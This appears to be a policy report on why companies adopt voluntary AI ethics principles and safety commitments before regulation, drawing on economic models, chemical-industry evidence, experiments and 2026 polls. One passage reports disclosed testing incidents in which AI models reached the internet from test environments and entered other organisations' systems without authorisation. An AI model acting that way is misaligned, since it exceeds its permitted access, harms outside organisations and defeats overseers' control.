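# Why companies adopt AI ethics principles before regulation, and how the principles shape product safety

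## What voluntary AI principles are and which laws they came before

Voluntary AI principles are public statements of values, such as fairness, privacy and safety, that a company adopts for its AI products without being legally required to. Technology companies began to publish many of them around 2016. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent documents of this kind, in which the count rose from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Companies made more specific promises in 2023 and 2024, some of them jointly to governments. Laws written for the most capable AI models came after these promises.

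The products discussed here are mostly generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, which learn patterns from very large collections of text, images or sound and produce similar material on request. Many company principles are older than these products. When the philosopher Paul de Laat surveyed the field in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021), he left out OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, because it had only just begun to sell anything. Early principles suited software that sorts people more than software that talks to them. For instance, Google's 2018 fairness principle grew out of existing rules against bias in housing, employment and financial products, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary *Google Is the Latest to Recognize Value of Adopting Ethical Standards*.

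### Principles, commitments and frameworks

A voluntary principle is a general statement of values. One of Microsoft's is that "AI systems should treat all people fairly." It has no deadline and no test that a product could fail.

A voluntary commitment is a promise of specific conduct, often made with other companies or to a government, that carries no legal penalty of its own. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), agreed with the Biden administration, leading AI companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope." Outsiders can partly check this, since they can see whether a report exists, but the wording is loose. The document doesn't define "significant", and "within scope" covers only generative models more powerful overall than the best one the company had at the time, which excluded chatbots already on the market.

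A safety framework is a company document that names dangerous model capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets out what the company must do when a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish these frameworks. Their pledge, listed in the AGORA policy database as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable, explain what mitigations (changes meant to reduce the harm) will keep a model below them, and describe what happens if a model crosses one. Signatories also agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep it below the thresholds.

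The 2023 list had no such conditional rule. Its signatories promised red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before others do. But GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that nothing in the list tied the results to the decision to release, or even required senior staff to see them first. A framework supplies that link, at least on paper, but the companies still write their own thresholds, and under the Seoul pledge they may change their approach later if they explain the change in public. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* noted that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 had all issued frameworks by the follow-up summit in France in early 2025, each under a different name.

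These types overlap more than their definitions suggest. Google called its 2018 principles "concrete standards", and alongside them it pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, which is a promise about conduct. *Large businesses launch their own AI ethics initiatives*, published by AI Business, collects several companies' lists of principles. The list from the German engineering group Bosch includes the principle that no AI should decide matters affecting people without a human arbiter, which is much easier to check than a promise of fairness. It makes more sense to classify these documents sentence by sentence than by their titles.

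### What the principles usually contain

Microsoft's six principles are typical of voluntary AI principles. The table lists each with an example of how a generative AI product could fail to meet it.

| Principle | Microsoft's aim | An example of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AI treats all people fairly | An image generator draws every doctor as a man |
| Reliability and safety | AI performs reliably and safely | A chatbot confidently recommends a dangerous drug dose |
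| Privacy and security | AI is secure and respects privacy | A chatbot repeats one customer's data to another |
| Inclusiveness | AI empowers everyone and engages people | A blind user cannot operate the product |
| Transparency | People can understand AI systems | Users have no way to learn what the chatbot does badly |
| Accountability | People answer for AI systems | Nobody at the company has the job of answering for an error |

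The company's longer explanations are not always more specific. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* gives a reasonably concrete account of fairness, which covers the quality of service that different groups receive, the resources available to them, and stereotyping. The entry on reliability and safety describes little more than building systems in line with their design ideas, values and principles to avoid harm, which explains one principle by reference to others.

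Other companies' lists are similar. De Laat found 24 companies with serious in-house AI expertise that had committed to principles since 2016. Nineteen did so in their own words, and five only by joining an industry partnership. All 19 mentioned fairness or bias, 18 transparency, 17 security or safety, 13 privacy and 13 accountability. He warns that some of this agreement is only in the wording. "Transparency" could mean explaining how a system reached a particular prediction, or showing which inputs mattered most to it, and these require different engineering.

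Something similar is true of safety, the value most relevant to this report. Of the 17 companies that de Laat's table lists under this value, only eight used the word "safety". The others wrote about security, robustness or data protection, which mostly concern preventing intrusions and data leaks. A company could fully keep such a promise and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

### A short chronology

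- 2016: Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI, a coalition to develop good practice.
- 2018: Microsoft adopts its six principles, and in June Google publishes seven of its own.
- July 2023: seven companies agree to the White House commitments; nine more join within about a year.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks.
- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force, with duties that take effect in stages.
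- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, the first US state law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), and New York follows in December with the RAISE Act.
- September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls and audits.

The companies intended their 2023 promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but it was unclear when that would happen. According to another law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, the EU was still negotiating its Act that summer and US legislators were still gathering information, while China had just issued rules for generative AI. The phrase "before regulation" therefore fit the US and EU better than China, even in 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments,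 but it applied mainly to government, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, and is now defunct.

Companies continued to make voluntary promises after laws appeared. The Accord of 2026 came after the EU Act and both state laws, but before any federal statute, which may never come. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the pact "morally binding". According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the signatories agreed on first deadlines in early December, including one to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but the pledges remain voluntary.

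### The law that already applied

"Before regulation" means before laws written for AI. It has never meant without law.

Consumer protection law is the broadest example. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act makes unfair or deceptive business practices illegal whatever technology a company uses, and a public promise that misleads customers can count as deception. The Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023, the same month the White House announced its commitments. Tech Brew (2023) interviewed two academics, Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke, who both expected little from the commitments but saw the Commission as an effective regulator while there was no federal AI law.

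Discrimination law applied too. An employer who unlawfully rejects applicants is still liable if software ranked them. The White House fact sheet on the 2023 pledges, available as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions agencies using their existing powers against unlawful bias. Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product may owe damages to people the product injures, but it was much less clear how far this applied to software, particularly to a chatbot's words. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation began to apply on 25 May 2018, about two weeks before Google published its principles. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine remarked that Google's privacy principle was in some ways a subset of duties that largely applied already.

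Whether a principle goes beyond existing law affects how much credit it deserves. A company that promises fairness in hiring software may only be promising to obey employment law, so its later good conduct is weak evidence that the promise had an effect. Promises that went beyond existing law are more informative. In the United States in 2023, no general statute required a company to test a chatbot for dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results, or hold a model back because of them. The voluntary documents of 2023 and 2024 are largely about those steps.

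### What counts as product safety

For a chatbot or an image generator, product safety covers three sorts of harm. The first is harm to the user, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages someone in despair to hurt themselves. The second is harm to other people when a user deliberately misuses the product, for example to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, write a fraudulent email or get help with a weapon. The third is harm from actions the system takes that nobody requested. This was a fairly theoretical worry while chatbots only produced text, but it became a practical one once companies let models browse the web, run code and use other software.

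In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) recounts recent examples that the companies themselves disclosed. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents. Because these incidents happened during testing, even a perfect launch review, the internal check that decides whether and on what conditions a product may be released, could have come too late to prevent them.

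A measure against one of these harms may do nothing about another. For example, a filter that blocks nude images doesn't help a user in a mental health crisis. The voluntary documents also haven't covered all three harms evenly. Signatories of the 2023 commitments agreed that their red-teaming would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use and control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. That list doesn't include medical or emotional harm to the user, and the closest provision elsewhere in the document is a general promise to protect children. A company could therefore comply strictly with the commitments while its products did a good deal of harm to ordinary users.

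### Ethics washing

Within a few years of the first principles, critics were using the term "ethics washing", modelled on "greenwashing", for what they suspected companies of doing: using ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible without changing their conduct. De Laat takes his definition from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, who wrote of technology companies' "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour". In Green's definition, companies do this to defuse criticism and resist government regulation.

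The accusation of ethics washing combines a claim about motive with a claim about results, and one can be true without the other. A company might publish principles to reduce demand for a law by showing restraint, and still build real checks, perhaps because an empty promise would persuade nobody. Another might sincerely believe in its principles but never make them part of its engineers' daily work, which organisational researchers call decoupling. A self-interested motive therefore does not prove ethics washing, and only the company's conduct can show whether it took place.

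There is some early evidence about why companies adopted principles and whether they acted on them, but it is weak. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in 2018 that adopting principles might "limit (or block) potential new regulation". But they were outside commentators, and Google published its list while retreating from a military drone project under employee pressure, so fear of legislators was at most part of its motive. De Laat concluded from a web search that about three of the largest companies had taken valuable steps, chiefly by building and sharing software tools, and that the charge of ethics washing did not apply to them. He also counted about ten companies that publicly supported government regulation, mostly of high-risk uses. These findings show effort and count against the crudest version of the charge. But a tool for measuring bias makes a product fairer only if somebody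 uses it and acts on the result, and a company can sincerely ask for regulation while hoping it will be mild.

Why do companies make promises about AI that no law requires, and what do those promises change in the products people use? These two questions need different evidence.

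## Economic models of self-restraint before a law

A company might make a promise that no law requires because the promise makes a law less likely. Economists call this preemption, but "forestalling regulation" is clearer, since in American policy debates preemption usually means a federal law overriding state laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modeled the idea formally in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, later published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000. They wrote about pollution but thought the basic story applied more broadly. For AI companies, the equivalent of pollution control would be safety testing, filters or a delayed release.

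### The game, stage by stage

The model has identical firms and a larger number of identical consumers, who buy the firms' product and dislike its pollution.

In the first stage, the firms decide how much restraint to volunteer, if any, and their choice is binding. In the second, consumers see this choice and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning has a fixed cost, because people have to find out what the pollution does to them, find each other and agree on what to ask for. If they pay it, both sides lobby, and the government adds an amount of compulsory restraint that depends on how much each side spends. Otherwise there is no law. In the third stage, the firms compete to sell their product, bearing the cost of all the restraint from the first two stages.

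Consumers will accept less restraint than a law would impose, because they get voluntary restraint without effort but have to campaign for a law. Firms can predict this and offer just enough restraint to make a campaign not worth the trouble. A company usually deters a rival by making market entry less attractive, whereas these firms deter consumers from political action by making them more satisfied without it.

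When firms can profit by forestalling a law, they restrain themselves less as campaigning for the law gets more expensive. Above a certain cost, consumers wouldn't campaign even if firms did nothing, so firms do nothing. Restraint can also vanish when campaigning is very cheap, because the public then has little reason to accept voluntary restraint instead of a law.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented, and the example is simpler than the model. Suppose a campaign would secure 6 units of safety, the public values each unit at 2, and the campaign costs 5. If firms have already volunteered V units, a campaign adds 6 − V. The public campaigns only if

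2(6 − V) > 5,

that is, only if V is below 3.5. So firms volunteer 3.5 units, the public stays at home (assume it does so when the two options are equally good), and no law comes. The firms have avoided 2.5 units of restraint and the expense of fighting a campaign.

| Cost of a campaign | Net value of a campaign if firms do nothing | Restraint that forestalls the law |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 units |
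| 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 3.5 units |
| 0 | 12 − 0 = 12 | 6 units |

If campaigning costs the public 12, the law is worth no more to them than the campaign would cost, so firms can safely make no voluntary changes. If campaigning costs nothing, the public will campaign for any improvement, so firms would have to volunteer everything the law would have imposed and would save only their own spending on lobbying.

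In the full model, cheap campaigning is even worse for firms, because a later law adds to whatever they have volunteered. When firms volunteer more, the compulsory part shrinks by less than the volunteered part grows, so the total rises. Suppose each volunteered unit raises the eventual total by 0.2, so that a campaign would secure 6 + 0.2V. If campaigning is free, the public keeps campaigning until V reaches 7.5. Firms would then be volunteering 7.5 units to avoid a law that would have imposed 6 if they had done nothing. They would prefer the law unless fighting it would cost them more than the extra 1.5 units.

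The example treats the cost of organising and the cost of lobbying as one. Maxwell and colleagues separate them, and show that firms may still restrain themselves to forestall a law when organising is free, provided that lobbying is expensive enough.

### Who gains, and on what conditions

In the simple version, 3.5 volunteered units are worth 7 to the public, the same as it would have been left with after a campaign, so the firms take the whole gain. The public does better when volunteered restraint also raises what a campaign could win. With the same 0.2 effect and a campaign cost of 5, firms have to volunteer 4.375 units, which are worth 8.75 to the public. Both sides are then better off than if firms had done nothing and the public had fought for a law. This is the model's main welfare result, and it holds as long as lobbying by one side doesn't much change how effective the other side's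 lobbying is.

But the product in this example has 4.375 units of safety, compared with the 6 that the law would have produced. The public is better off only because it avoids the cost of a campaign. The outcome of a lobbying contest is also a fairly low standard for judging self-restraint. Maxwell and colleagues show that lobbying produces less pollution control than would be best for society, partly because each consumer is tempted to leave the campaigning to others.

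The result also holds only if the restraint binds firms and the public can see it. The paper's examples of binding restraint are strong ones, such as building pollution control into the production process or selling an environmental group the right to dictate how a company logs its forest. According to a footnote, non-binding restraint has no strategic effect because a fully rational public would ignore it.

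Real people may not ignore an unchecked promise. Suppose the public counts each promised unit of safety as half a unit, so that a promise of 7 units works as well as 3.5 real ones. If the firms then do nothing, the public gets no safety and no law, and has given up a campaign that would have left it 7 better off. Firms that intend to keep their promises would have to promise and deliver 7 units to match the effect of 3.5 proven ones, which is more than the law would have required. They would do much better to let outsiders check.

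Lyon, who helped develop the model, restated the argument in the magazine Regulation (2003). He thought this sort of self-restraint was unlikely to harm the public, because citizens who find it inadequate can still campaign with the resources they have saved. This defence is reasonable where people can tell what firms have done, but much weaker where they find out years later or never.

### Free riders, rivals and boycotts

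The analysis so far assumes that firms act together. If they act separately, each would prefer that the others provide the restraint that prevents a law. Maxwell and colleagues find that separate firms can still sometimes forestall a law, because a firm will do its share when that share is small and its refusal would trigger the campaign for a law. But this works over a narrower range of campaign costs, so separate firms sometimes volunteer no restraint where a united industry would. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust law should let companies agree on pollution limits. An antitrust suit in 2026 raised the question of whether AI companies may coordinate in this way, which remains unsettled. Jennifer Nash observes a related problem for trade associations, which is that firms can get much of the benefit of an association's lobbying without joining it.

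The model also leaves out firms that want a law. Its firms are identical and no new ones can enter the market, so none can gain from a rule that hurts its competitors more. Lyon's article describes a real firm that did gain, DuPont. By the 1970s its patents on CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, had expired, and profit margins were low. In 1988 the company volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. This showed regulators that a phase-out was affordable, and in 1990 governments tightened the Montreal Protocol to require one by 2000. DuPont had a large lead in substitutes and gained more than anyone. A voluntary promise can therefore encourage a law as well as forestall one, and this may also apply to the AI companies that de Laat found publicly supporting regulation.

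Consumers in the model also cannot punish a single firm, because they see only the industry's total pollution. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds boycotts and lets the parties act over time. When no regulator is ready to act in this model, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which is good for activists and bad for firms. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to forestall public rules, and the possibility of boycotts and self-regulation helps firms and hurts activists. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in the model but also causes delay. That delay weakens Lyon's reassurance that the public can always campaign later, because people go without the extra protection in the meantime.

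### Firms that copy instead of calculating

These models assume that companies calculate what they will gain from a promise. Sociologists have a rival explanation. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because society has come to regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look responsible and modern, and protects it from accusations of negligence. The paper's examples include companies adopting safety and pollution programmes as these become established in law, union thinking and public opinion.

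The formal structure that organisations are expected to have often gets in the way of efficient work, so they decouple the two. They rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspecting the work closely. Without anyone lying, a company could hire a responsible AI team because serious AI companies have one, assume that the team is doing its job, and never notice that the company releases products without the team's advice.

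The two explanations make different predictions. If companies are forestalling a law, their promises should grow when a law looks likely and the public can organise, and they should offer about as much as it takes to stop a campaign. If companies are copying each other, similarly worded promises should spread even to companies that no legislator is thinking of regulating, and should outlast the threat of a law. The similar lists of principles that de Laat collected fit the copying explanation quite well, but they are weak evidence for it because companies facing the same threat might also write similar lists.

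### What happened in the chemical industry

The best data for testing these ideas come from American chemical plants. A 1986 law required companies to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the government published the first figures in 1989.

Maxwell and colleagues used these reports to test their main prediction, that a greater threat of regulation produces more voluntary restraint. They studied 17 chemicals whose releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. Nobody can measure the threat of a law directly, so as a proxy they used each state's membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, reasoning that more members make a campaign easier to organise. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a fall in releases per dollar of goods shipped equal to about 5% of the national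 average. The general downward trend was larger, about 9% of that average every year.

It is hard to be sure that the threat of a law caused the difference. Environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states, so the authors used a predicted membership figure, based partly on education and voting. That works only if education and voting have no other connection with pollution, but states with more educated residents might have newer factories. Investors may also have contributed. The authors cite Konar and Cohen, who found that the firms whose share prices fell most when the first figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Experimental tests of forestalling avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter sets the threat.

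A second set of studies concerns an actual promise. In 1989, five years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required practices such as having a programme for reducing waste, but did not specify how much waste to cut. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks and had expelled nobody for falling short.

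King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Large, well-known firms joined the chemical industry's self-regulation program more often, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect, but so did firms that polluted more than others of their type. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the study found no sign that membership sped up improvement, and weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

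Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over those years. Together with the state figures, this suggests that compulsory disclosure and outside pressure reduced pollution more than signing the promise did.

The findings on accidents differ from those on emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in the voluntary code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, a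 voluntary code may work best where it helps companies do something already in their interest.

The programme required third-party certification from 2005, but certification made less difference than one might hope. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' plants still emitted more than other plants, and that certification did not change how fast their emissions fell relative to non-members'. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Perhaps this is because an auditor can confirm that a company has the required procedures without learning whether they achieve much.

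Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after Responsible Care began. Alongside the emissions results, this looks like the half-believed promise, because member companies gained protection from each other's bad news without polluting less than non-members. None of these studies shows that the programme prevented a law, which would require knowing what law would otherwise have passed.

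### What does not carry over to AI

Companies largely set their own targets and reported on themselves under both Responsible Care and the AI commitments of 2023 and 2024. Responsible Care's record is a reason to be wary of such promises, but AI differs from chemicals in several ways.

The most obvious difference between AI and the chemical industry is that AI's harms are harder to measure. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is one of them. Chemical plants reported pounds of named substances every year, but nobody has a comparable count of the bad medical advice, fraud or emotional harm that each chatbot causes, so the public can't easily see how much restraint it is getting. AI restraint is also easier to undo. A company that has rebuilt a factory around a cleaner process won't readily rebuild it again, but an AI company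 can loosen a chatbot's filter in an update, and the Seoul pledge lets signatories change their approach if they explain why. Both differences make AI less like the case in which, according to the model, everyone gains.

AI companies differ, and new ones keep appearing. New companies aren't bound by the promises that existing ones made, which makes free riding worse. A leading company that already tests heavily might welcome a law that forces its rivals to do the same, as DuPont did.

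Finally, in the model, the public knows that a campaign will produce some regulation. Americans campaigning for a federal AI law can't be sure of this. If a campaign in the invented example has only an even chance of success, its expected benefit halves, and firms can forestall it with 1 unit of restraint instead of 3.5. If the chance falls below about 42%, they don't need to offer any. By this logic, companies should promise very little when Congress seems unlikely to act, yet six of them signed the White House Accord in 2026 with no federal statute in prospect. Fear of a federal statute alone doesn't explain why they signed. They may also have been worried about state laws or about displeasing the president.

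## Experiments and polls on voluntary rules

The forestalling model assumes that people lose interest in campaigning for a law once they see companies restraining themselves. This is hard to check by observing real industries, because companies tend to volunteer more when people are already demanding a law. A voluntary programme can therefore appear alongside strong demand for regulation even while it is reducing that demand. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about the programme.

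### Voluntary programmes and the demand for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental laws: voters, activists (reached with help from the conservation group Audubon) and government officials. They measured how learning about voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to limit some harm without being legally required to, affected participants' demand for government regulation. Even relatively modest programmes reduced support for stricter rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

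The first result is close to the prediction of the model, in which companies also offer less than a law would impose. The membership result adds to the problem of free riding, because people were also less impressed by a programme that only some companies joined, perhaps because the others would go on causing harm. AI companies would find it hard to present their whole industry as having joined such a programme.

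Participants in such an experiment respond to a description of restraint rather than to actual restraint. Malhotra, writing for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), described such restraint as a possible signal to citizens, activists and politicians. The signal can influence them even when the company's promise is empty.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) provides some support from outside the United States. It used a national referendum in Switzerland and reached the conclusion in its title. A live referendum brings the question closer to a real political decision than most surveys do.

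But voluntary action can also increase support for regulation. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* gives the example of McDonald's, which decided to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Its customers might conclude that companies are handling the problem and a law against cages is unnecessary, or that cages are a real problem that the law should address. Dana and Nadler (2019) tested these two possibilities in a pair of studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. They found that announcing a change in corporate practice can increase support for a law requiring that practice, although the effect depended on the listener's political orientation. They suggest that legislators might use corporate endorsements when explaining an issue to the public.

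These findings can be reconciled because they concern different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already announced, whereas Malhotra and colleagues considered laws stricter than the voluntary programme. Someone could take a company's announcement as proof that a practice is affordable, support making every company follow it, and still feel less need for anything stricter. A conjecture for AI is that publishing safety frameworks makes a law requiring such frameworks more popular and a law in which the government sets the thresholds less popular, which would suit the companies.

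All this evidence concerns what people say they want. None of the experimenters could observe whether a legislature passed fewer laws as a result. In the model, the public gives up a costly campaign, but survey respondents spend nothing when they support a law or stop supporting one. The activists' answers are probably the most informative, because activists do spend time and money on campaigns.

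### Managers who hear about a law

The model also assumes that companies take more care when a law looks likely. Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb tested something close to this in an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers, which they summarised in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*. They assigned managers at random to a control group or to one of four kinds of information:

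- the prospect of a general AI statute, like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large firms assess their own AI systems;
- regulation by the agency for the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare;
- a reminder that existing law on injuries, employment and civil rights already covers AI;
- data privacy law, like the California Consumer Privacy Act.

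The managers then rated the importance of layoffs, bias, safety, privacy and transparency. They also said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, and divided a hypothetical AI budget among six kinds of spending.

All four kinds of information made managers consider safety more important. The effects on concern about bias and transparency were less clear, and none of the information made managers care more about layoffs. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that the effect was strongest for safety because accidents are concrete and measurable, while bias is harder to define and fix. All four kinds of information also reduced the number of processes in which managers planned to adopt AI, which averaged about 3.4 across the sample. The trade-off between concern and adoption was sharper in smaller firms. It appeared in healthcare and retail but not in the automotive sector.

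The budgets are more revealing than the ratings, because managers had to spend less on one thing to spend more on another. On average, they gave about 15% of the budget to AI strategy. Three of the four treatments (all except data privacy) raised this share by two to three percentage points, with the money coming mainly from the budgets for training current employees and buying AI packages from outside suppliers. Managers also planned to hire more managers, but no more technical staff. This looks like preparation for dealing with regulators, which may be sensible, but moving money from staff training to strategy doesn't obviously make a product safer.

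So the prospect of a law seems to get managers' attention, which is consistent with the idea that companies act to forestall one. But the experiment is weak evidence about AI developers, because the managers were deciding how far to adopt AI in their businesses, and it predates ChatGPT. They also reported only intentions, and could rate safety as important without having to act on it. No group read a set of voluntary principles, so the experiment can't show whether the prospect of a law influences managers more than such principles do.

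The reminder about existing law changed managers' answers even though it gave them no information about new rules, so part of the effect may come simply from making people think about a subject. If so, written ethical principles might have a similar effect on the people who build software.

### Developers who read a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the effect of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others learned that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw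 a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then worked through 11 cases, which the researchers had adapted from an online programmers' forum and an earlier experiment on business ethics. The cases covered topics such as collecting user data, being honest with customers and deciding whether to report a problem. For each case, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

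The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any case, for students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. In that case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%).

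The experiment provides evidence against a large effect from reading this code, but it was too small to rule out a small or moderate one. By a standard calculation, a comparison of 49 people with 56 has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 27 percentage points or more. In one case about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without it. That gap wasn't significant after McNamara and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons. They note that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

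Members of the control group also heard that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a single sentence about values. That sentence may have done some good, but the comparison would not show it because both groups heard it.

People's choices were more clearly associated with knowing about a real scandal than with the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw how their choices resembled notorious ones. However, students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

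Participants in this experiment read the code once, didn't have to defend their choices to a colleague, and faced no consequences for ignoring it. The experiment therefore can't show that launch reviews, which enforce rules, are useless. But it does weaken the case that publishing principles and asking engineers to keep them in mind is enough to change a company's products.

### American opinion on voluntary AI rules in 2026

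According to two polls from June 2026, Americans are not content to leave AI safety to companies, which suggests that voluntary promises have not satisfied the public.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, of whom 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Support for required review was lower, at 50%, among voters aged 18 to 34. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the survey company Verasight, reports a poll of 1,690 adults taken a week later. Respondents were about three times as likely to give the government the final say in a dispute over safety as to give it to the companies, but many had no view.

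| Choice | Required or government-led | Voluntary or company-led | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the most capable models (AI Policy Institute) | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Who should lead on safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Final say in a safety dispute (Verasight) | 49% | 16% | 35% |

The sponsors and the wording deserve some caution. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, designed and administered its own questionnaire. It used volunteers from online panels, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for how such volunteers may differ from other voters. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. That is reassuring about the panel, but it doesn't show whether the wording of the questions influenced the answers.

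The wording of the questions clearly affected the answers. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the first option mentioned bioweapons and AI escaping human control, while the second left all responsibility for illegal activity with users and was unlikely to be popular. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%, so a majority very likely supports it, though the size of that majority is uncertain. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, an academic survey of 2,000 American adults, also found strong support for oversight of the most powerful systems.

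In a poll that Verasight sponsored itself, 89% of adults supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests, and 89% supported independent review before deployment. The answer options probably raised some of the poll's highest figures. The published options on disclosure range from strong support to strong opposition, with none for people without an opinion. An AI Policy Institute poll that allowed for undecided respondents found 71% in favour of mandatory safety testing before release and 13% against.

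Verasight also asked why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry. Some 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 15% said public interest and self-interest counted equally, and 9% said the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public. The remaining 33% didn't know. Each answer included an explanation, and the most popular one described companies as shaping rules in their own favour, which may have suggested a motive to people who hadn't thought of one. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* adds that the survey took place during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model.

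This question was about laws that companies recommend, so it doesn't directly measure how people regard voluntary promises. Suspicion of companies' motives also doesn't necessarily prevent voluntary rules from forestalling regulation. In the economic model, the public accepts restraint from selfish companies because it can rely on that restraint. Neither poll included a question about whether people expect AI companies to keep their promises.

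### Whether forestalling works for AI

No published experiment appears to have tested forestalling on AI itself. Such a test would involve telling some people about companies' safety promises, then comparing their support for a law with everyone else's. The closest study is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in which participants choose between pairs of invented proposals that vary in several features, including whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation. This design can show whom people want to write the rules, but not whether voluntary restraint makes them want fewer rules, because both proposals are regulations and neither describes anything companies have already done.

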